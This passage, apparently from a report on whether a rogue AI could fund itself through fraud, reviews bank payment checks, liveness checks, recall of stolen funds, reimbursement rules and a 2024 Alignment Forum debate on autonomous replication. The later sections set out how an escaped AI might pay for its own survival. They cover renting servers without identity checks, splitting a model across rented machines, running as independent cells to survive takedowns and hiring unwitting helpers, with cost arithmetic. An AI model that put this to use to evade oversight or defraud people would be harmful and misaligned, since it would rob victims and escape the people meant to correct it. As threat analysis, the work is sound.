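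Small payments are harder to catch. British romance-scam victims made an average of 9.7 payments each in 2025, often starting with small amounts that don't look unusual. By the time the amounts are large, the customer has already paid the recipient several times.

### Liveness checks when an account is opened

A thief needs an account to receive the money. People who open one online usually send a selfie, which software compares with the photo on an identity document. A liveness check is meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Some checks require the applicant to turn their head or follow a light, while others test the picture for unnatural texture or a lack of depth.

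To pass a selfie check, thieves can hold a fake up to the camera or bypass the camera and feed a deepfake straight into the app. BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two fraud-prevention companies that wrote a foreword to the UK Finance report, describe criminals using the second method, "selfie injections", but don't measure how often it works. One countermeasure is to test whether the video comes from a real camera on an unmodified phone, which doesn't require judging the face.

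Defences that judge whether a face is real have to be updated constantly as new fakes appear. Developers train deepfake detectors on fakes from existing generators, and the detectors tend to do worse on fakes from new ones. A delay may also reveal a fake. In trials by Firc and colleagues, face-swapping typically added about a second to the time a requested gesture took, but faster software would remove that delay.

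Voice cloning has not yet made voice checks useless, at least in Britain. Some banks there identify telephone customers by their voices, and UK Finance still calls voice recognition effective. Telephone banking fraud fell by 53 per cent in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. But UK Finance adds that fewer people now bank by phone, so the fall is only modest evidence that the checks withstand cloning.

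A money mule passes every one of these tests because the mule is a real person with real documents. Banks therefore also watch how an account is used after it opens, for example whether it receives large sums from strangers and is emptied within minutes. UK Finance counted 12,438 mules disrupted in 2025.

### Tracing and recall

The Singapore payment of 26 March 2025 got past every check before the money left. The finance director had signed a non-disclosure agreement for a fake lawyer, and he sent the money from the company's HSBC account to a mule account in Singapore. More than US$494,000 then went on to Hong Kong.

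The victim alerted HSBC on 27 March, after the scammers asked for more money. HSBC told the Singapore police, who contacted their counterparts in Hong Kong. By the next day, Hong Kong police had frozen all the money that had reached Hong Kong, and Singapore police had seized the remaining US$5,000 or so from the first account, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

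The recovery worked even though the deepfake had completely fooled the finance director. It also depended on the scammers asking for more money. If they hadn't, the director might not have noticed the fraud for days, and the scammers could have moved the money again.

Police have built faster channels for these requests. Singapore and Hong Kong belong to FRONTIER+, a network launched in October 2024 that links anti-scam centres in seven jurisdictions. INTERPOL's rapid payment-intervention service helped recover more than S$300,000 that a Singapore trading company had lost to business email compromise, according to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Recovery Of More Than SGD 300,000* (2025).

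Police forces tend to publicise their successes, so figures from Frontier Economics are more representative. British firms recovered 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims, and got back at least some money in 28 per cent of cases. The 16 per cent figure is close to the 20 per cent recovery rate assumed in the rough budgets for a self-funding AI. If laundering costs 15 per cent of what remains, the AI would keep 71 cents of each stolen dollar instead of 68.

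### Making institutions pay

A bank has more reason to stop a fraud if it has to cover the loss. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half, so a bank that lets money mules open accounts now shares the cost of the fraud. The rules protect individuals, very small businesses and charities. They exclude card payments, international transfers and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges. Firms can refuse customers who were very careless, although they had rejected only 3 per cent of claims on that ground by March 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

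In June 2026 Britain was still the only country that required reimbursement for this kind of fraud, according to Seers, a Reuters journalist. Other governments have made institutions liable only if they fail in specific duties.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, which began in December 2024, covers phishing scams in which the thief obtains the victim's login details and makes the payment. The bank bears the loss if it neglected duties such as sending alerts or imposing a 12-hour delay after someone activates a new security token. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to filter scam texts, the phone company pays. The customer bears the loss if both companies met their duties. The framework excludes payments that victims make themselves, so it wouldn't have covered the deepfake Zoom call.

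Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, a 2025 law, is aimed at banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Businesses the government brings under it must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. They face large fines if they don't, and victims can claim compensation from a business that broke the rules.

Banks in the euro area have had to offer a payee-name check since October 2025. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. Online platforms that knowingly left fraudulent content up would have to compensate the banks. Including platforms makes sense, because UK Finance traces 66 per cent of cases, and 32 per cent of losses, to online sources.

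### What happened after the British rules

Frontier Economics estimates that in the first year of the British rules, losses from the transfers they mainly cover were about 21 per cent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Those losses fell from £181 to £116 per million pounds sent. Complying with the rules cost the firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year.

UK Finance, however, reported that losses from authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. The two results are compatible because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the payment happens. Investment scams can take around 18 months to be discovered, so many of those in the 2025 total probably began before the rules took effect. UK Finance's total also includes business and international payments.

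Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying, to keep its comparison fair. UK Finance objects that this misses slow investment and romance scams, and Frontier Economics agrees that it can't yet judge the effect on those. These scams matter most for this report because they are the ones that scammers carry out mostly by writing messages.

It is also hard to know how much of the fall the rules caused, because they applied to every firm at once and left no comparison group. Frontier Economics points out that the five firms receiving the most fraud relative to their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five receiving the least cut it by 23 per cent at most. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, because firms with an unusually bad year tend to have a more ordinary one next. But the interviews suggest that the rules did have an effect.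 One firm that hadn't previously signed up to voluntary refunds said the prospect of paying led its chief executive to order a review. The firm then added new fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments and clearer name warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

Fraud seems to have moved as well as fallen. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses through international transfers, which the rules exclude, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. That £39 million increase is over half the size of the £73 million fall, although the two figures use different dates and can't simply be subtracted. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been growing since early 2023, well before the rules took effect, so displacement explains at most part of the rise.

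### AI on the defending side

Potential victims can use AI too. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send around 15 million messages a month to check for scams. If the ratio is right, scammers would send at least 5 million a month.

The ratio doesn't show that ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. One scam script can reach thousands of people, while a check usually protects one person, who was already suspicious. OpenAI also can't count scammers it fails to recognise or those who use other models. Older Americans, who worry most about scams, use this defence least. In a survey OpenAI cites, 16 per cent of them had used AI to help spot a scam, against 36 per cent of all adults.

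Scammers adapt quickly to defences. OpenAI saw some scammers in Cambodia telling ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. When WhatsApp banned a network's fake investment groups, the scammers wrote messages blaming the ban on a competitor's false reports.

Defenders gain most when they share what they know. UK Finance says that sharing banks' intelligence with one large platform improved the platform's detection of fraudulent adverts by 30 per cent. An advert that the platform blocks never reaches a victim, however good the chatbot behind it is.

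### Would these barriers stop a rogue AI?

The strongest barriers examine the payment, which is a reason to think they would also work against an AI. A name check gives the same warning whether a person or a program wrote the email. Banks looking for mule accounts check where money comes from and how fast it leaves, and the police in Hong Kong could freeze an account without knowing who had been on the Zoom call. More convincing voices, faces and conversation would give an AI no direct advantage against these defences. British data support this argument, because losses have been falling for the impersonation frauds that these checks suit best.

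The checks reduce fraud but don't come close to ending it. If a defence cut the takings of a scam earning $4,838 a day by 21 per cent, the scam would still bring in about $3,820 a day, enough to run 127 agents at $30 a day each. Such a cut might hurt a gang, but a small AI agent that needs only one average payment every two months could easily keep running.

Protection also varies widely between countries and banks. An AI could approach people in any country whose language it writes, and would presumably learn to prefer victims whose banks check payments least. Even in Singapore, where police work is fast, a later victim lost at least S$4.9 million after a faked Zoom call with the prime minister, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026).

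Laws change slowly, whereas an AI agent could rewrite its story in an afternoon. The British regulator settled its reimbursement rules in December 2023, they took effect ten months later, and it planned to consult on revising them only in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). Banks can adjust their fraud models and block a known mule much faster than governments can legislate, but they still need someone to report the scam, which romance victims may not do for months.

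Cryptocurrency is the largest gap, because victims who buy the coins themselves pass the identity checks for the scammer. The payment also passes the bank's check on the payee's name, since the exchange account is in the victim's own name. In Britain, the bank doesn't have to refund the victim if the money is later stolen. The bank can still hold the payment and ask what it is for, and the exchange can do the same before it releases the coins, but no bank can recall the coins once they reach the scammer's wallet.

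## Whether ordinary criminal skill would be enough

Payment checks reduce fraud but don't end it, and people with no great talent still make a living from fraud. Perhaps a rogue AI wouldn't need to be brilliant either. Safety researchers who debated this in 2024 mostly agreed that the skills involved are fairly ordinary, but they disagreed about how long an AI with those skills would last and whether it would matter if it did.

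### The 2024 debate

The argument took place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in the comments under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2024) of the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. Segerie asked whether an AI could earn enough to rent the hardware it runs on. If a graphics processor costs a dollar an hour, the AI would have to earn a dollar an hour, continuously and without help. If it could, copies could pay for more copies, and Segerie expected their number to grow quickly before levelling off. Segerie thought that once anyone could download such a model, it would probably be too late to get rid of it.

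Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, didn't find this threat compelling. He argued that a rogue AI would live at the edges of society, fighting off attempts to find it and shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve itself as fast as the leading developers improved their models, with far less computing power. If it grew large enough to spend large sums, it would have to fool the police too. Ngo thought that a superintelligence could do all this, but that people overrated the danger from models at or slightly above human level.

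Nobody in the exchange thought the work would take exceptional skill. Ngo said that most people could do the sort of tasks involved in buying computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that the whole job would take a decent but not amazing software engineer, and Ngo conceded that this was probably right. Greenblatt added that rogue AIs would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no criminal organisation has had. Ngo replied that using more of this labour would make them easier to detect. He thought it would be hard to stop the crimes but relatively easy to stop the AIs from paying for computing power.

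Hjalmar Wijk of METR disagreed about the computing power. Large numbers of processors around the world were untracked, and an AI could buy or rent them from many places with hardly any identity checks. It could also recruit people to buy more, or have them set up a fake start-up. If the United States and its allies tightened the rules, other countries might not. To evade the police, the AIs could operate as dozens or hundreds of separate "cells", each working out its own security. Insurgencies and hacker networks have been very hard to eliminate, even when governments put great effort into it. Wijk thought much of this would be challenging but that none of it required superhuman ability.

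Wijk kept his claim small. He didn't argue that rogue AIs could get 5 per cent of the world's processors or compete with a well-funded company, or that these skills alone would let an AI take over or do significant damage. He also expected rogue AIs' position to worsen as the world handled new chips more carefully.

Wijk was asking whether people could get rid of every rogue AI, while Ngo was mainly asking whether the survivors would matter. Both could be right if a few AIs survived on crime for years but never became more than a nuisance. Greenblatt suggested that even a contained population of rogue AIs might matter, because it could make AI development harder to slow down. Ngo answered that a world able to agree on a big slowdown could also agree to throttle the rogue AIs. Greenblatt thought this would reduce the risk without removing it, and guessed that powerful rogue AIs could make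 a serious effort to slow down about 20 per cent less likely to work.

### Could sellers refuse to serve it?

Their clearest factual disagreement was over buying computing power. One commenter had rented three servers the previous week, each with eight H100 processors, without being asked for identification. That's a single anecdote, and it doesn't show how much hardware such sellers have. But it suggests that Ngo's phrase "relatively easy" described what governments could do if they tried, since they evidently weren't doing it.

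Larger models need more hardware. Greenblatt thought that a powerful model might fill 8 to 12 of these servers. Wijk worked through an example with 20, each holding one slice of the model and passing its results to the next. The connections between servers limit the speed. If each token (a word or part of one) requires sending 32 kilobytes over a link that carries one gigabyte a second, the limit is about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to be realistic and found that the servers would still be using 20 to 25 per cent of their computing capacity. He called the arrangement borderline but probably workable. An AI might then be able to use separately rented machines with ordinary data-centre connections instead of a purpose-built cluster.

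At $480 a day each, 20 servers cost $9,600 a day, nearly three times what a scam at the higher Chainalysis yield would bring in after losses. The servers could run hundreds of conversations at once, so the AI might earn that much, but it would have to start with far more than one scam's income. A smaller model on a single server is affordable but less capable. The "ordinary skill" argument therefore depends on a model that is good enough to run the crimes and small enough for the proceeds to cover its costs. Such a model becomes easier to build each year as small models improve.

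An agent that uses someone else's model avoids the hardware problem. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post by eggsyntax, considers agents built on OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to tools. Such agents differ from one another in about 50 kilobytes of text, which an agent can copy to a new server in about a second. The copy then sends its requests to the same kind of commercial model. This mostly moves Ngo's obstacle from the companies that rent out processors to those that sell access to models. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought that these companies could intervene very effectively, because downloadable models were still bad at long tasks. The post put the chance of serious harm that year below 20 per cent, not counting scams started by people.

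Published tests give Ngo some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) stated that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to get cloud computing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026), a survey, cites a study in which models could start up cloud servers but struggled with identity verification and couldn't replicate from start to finish. Models have improved since those tests, and the February report's statement that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks" is already out of date. Identity checks also stop an AI only when the seller requires them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of program that such checks wouldn't stop, because it runs on machines it has taken over.

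### Being noticed and being stopped

Ngo's point about detection applies especially well to fraud, because it leaves victims who complain. An AI with an honest income would attract less attention. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect a loss of control, describes a scenario in which an escaped agent pays for some of its computing power with bug bounties, the rewards companies give for reporting security flaws. This income leaves no victims to report a loss to their bank. An AI that chose fraud because it was easier than honest work would also be choosing the income most likely to attract the police.

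However, many criminals carry on after being noticed. Journalists can count new scam compounds in Myanmar on satellite images, yet the compounds keep operating because nobody with power over the area closes them for good. Detection would lead to a rogue AI being shut down only if someone traced the crimes to particular servers and whoever controlled those servers cooperated.

Another commenter in the 2024 debate doubted that governments would try very hard. The commenter knew of no law against an AI existing on its own, and noted that a response would require action by dozens of countries, or cyberattacks on servers in foreign ones. They gave only about a 60 per cent chance that the response would be cautious enough to hunt down every autonomous AI. This doubt seems to apply less to an AI that supports itself through fraud, because fraud is already illegal and gives the police a reason to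 act.

Even a government willing to act might hesitate. *Elias Schmied's Shortform* considers AI copies that have escaped to hacked data centres. Removing all of them would be difficult and might require states to work together. Schmied also argues against trying as hard as possible to delete them, because there is a good chance that the AIs wouldn't be deeply hostile.

### The criminals who failed

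Criminals are often unskilled and still make money. Workers in scam compounds follow scripts, and buyers of the original Zeus malware could pay someone else to configure it. But these examples don't show how often unskilled criminals fail, since investigators mostly study criminals who succeeded, and those who earned nothing leave little to trace.

Suppose that 100 people each start a scam. Ninety earn nothing and give up, and ten earn $518 a day, the lower of the two Chainalysis yields. Anyone tracing the payments would see only the ten and conclude that a scam earns $518 a day. The average over all 100 is about $52, or $35 after losses. That would still just cover an agent at $30 a day, but it is less than a tenth of the cost of a server. These proportions are invented, since nobody knows how many beginners fail, but they show how much the known cases could overstate average earnings.

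Criminals who stay in business tend to have advantages that have little to do with skill. Compound bosses arrange protection from local officials, and some gangs work from countries that won't extradite them. Established criminals also have reputations among other criminals and can meet people in person. An AI that could do every task as well as an average scammer would still lack much of what ordinary criminals depend on.

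But some of those advantages matter only because criminals have bodies. A gang needs a safe country because the police can imprison its members. They couldn't imprison an AI or deter it with the threat of prison. Its servers could still be shut down, so it would need a hosting company that ignores complaints, which is probably easier to find than a police chief who protects criminals.

Competition might be a bigger problem. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post from 2026, gives a roughly 35 per cent chance of something like a flood of self-funding agents running on openly available models within a few years. One commenter replied that such an agent couldn't survive alone, even by breaking the law, because cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would run the same models more cheaply and take over the criminal market. Another commenter thought that illegal opportunities would remain, because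 legitimate businesses wouldn't use them up.

The reply about cartels is more convincing for services that criminals sell to each other, such as hacking, where a cheaper rival takes the customer. Scammers don't compete on price. Rival scams make victims poorer and more suspicious, but thousands of gangs already operate side by side, and an agent that costs $30 a day to run needs very little of the money. Competition would probably limit how many rogue agents could fund themselves through fraud without driving out all of them.

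### Many cells with the same weakness

A person who tries one scam will probably fail, but an AI could offset the high failure rate among beginners by starting 100 scams and relying on their average return. In the invented example, 100 agents would together take in about $3,500 a day after losses, against costs of $3,000. Separate cells similarly spread the risk of being caught.

Splitting an operation into cells protects it only if the cells fail independently. If 20 cells each have an independent 50 per cent chance of being caught in any month, the probability of losing all 20 in the same month is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the survivors can replace the rest. But suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance each month that investigators discover something all the cells have in common and use it to remove every one. The probability that at least one cell survives a year is then at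 most 0.95¹², or 54 per cent, however many cells there are.

Copies of one model are likely to choose similar targets, phrase their messages in similar ways and fall for the same tricks, so a filter built to catch one may catch them all. If they buy access to the same commercial model, its provider could recognise the pattern and close their accounts together. A commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of an agent that splits one ether, a unit of cryptocurrency, equally among 100 copies. If a thief emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would carry on, provided that the same trick didn't work on them. Shared weaknesses are less of a problem for human gangs, because their members have different habits and make different mistakes.

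Wijk anticipated some of this, since he assumed that each cell would have enough labour to work out different security measures from the others. The cells could use different models, hosts and scams. But cells can't rescue each other if they share no wallets or accounts, or warn each other if they never communicate. The agents in AISI's hacking test reused each other's accounts, which would have given an investigator a link between them. The test wasn't about staying hidden, though, so it's only weak evidence about what a careful AI would do.

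A takedown that misses a few cells may not achieve much. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in an operation against the malware Emotet, but eggsyntax points out that it was spreading again within a year. The commenter who described the wallets compares a partial takedown to an unfinished course of antibiotics, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. But Emotet had people behind it who could rebuild, while a surviving AI cell would have to rebuild on its own with whatever money it had left.

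### Hiring the missing parts

When someone lists things an AI lacks, the usual reply is that it could hire people or deceive them into helping. Wijk's argument already relies on this to explain how an AI would buy hardware. The idea is plausible, because some of Conti's staff didn't know they were working for a ransomware gang.

Some schemes might need fewer helpers. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* describes a hypothetical agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme using a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract would collect the money and pay it out without mules. If the agent were also spread over many computers, it might be impossible to take down the agent or the contract, or to confiscate the funds. The agent would still have to persuade people to join the scheme, and it would have to exchange the coins for computing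 power.

Protection and a reputation are harder to get by hiring people. An AI could build good reviews on a criminal marketplace under a false name, but that takes time, and the reviews disappear if the marketplace closes. It might pay a middleman to bribe an official, but it couldn't easily tell whether the official got the money. Hiring people therefore fills some of the gaps, but supervising strangers who can run off with the takings requires more skill than writing scam messages.

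If an AI can manage that, what remains of Wijk's claim is still worrying. An AI of roughly human ability could plausibly survive on small-scale crime by hiring people who don't know they are working for an AI. The need for helpers is a bigger obstacle to growth, because running a thousand servers would take many more accounts and many more people who might talk.

### Evidence that would change minds

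The lack of a known case so far is only weak evidence that none exists, because a small agent that paid its bills would look much like any other customer. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes a comment by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, that it "isn't obvious how many rogue AIs there are today".

The best evidence for Wijk's side would be if investigators found an agent that had paid for its own servers with stolen money for several months, with nobody topping up its wallet. The evidence would be stronger still if the agent had replaced accounts after losing them. Researchers could also learn a good deal without any crime by trying to rent servers under a range of false identities, with the knowledge of the sellers' parent companies or a regulator. They could then measure how much hardware a customer who couldn't pass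 a check could rent. Ngo would be right that buying computing power is the place to stop a rogue AI if the total was a few hundred processors, and wrong, at least under current rules, if it was hundreds of thousands.

Testing the agents themselves would also help. In *Personality Self-Replicators*, eggsyntax proposes measuring whether an agent can set up and fund an account with a host that is hard to shut down, then keep itself running there for a week. A longer test could add simulated victims, banks that freeze accounts and helpers who sometimes steal. If capable models kept running out of money in that test, that would be evidence against the idea that average skill is enough.

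Takedowns would be the most direct test of the argument about cells. If defenders repeatedly found one copy of a rogue agent and used it to remove all the others within days, that would show the cells were less separate than Wijk supposed. If new copies kept appearing under different names and with different methods, as Emotet did with human help, Ngo's case would depend on the survivors staying small.
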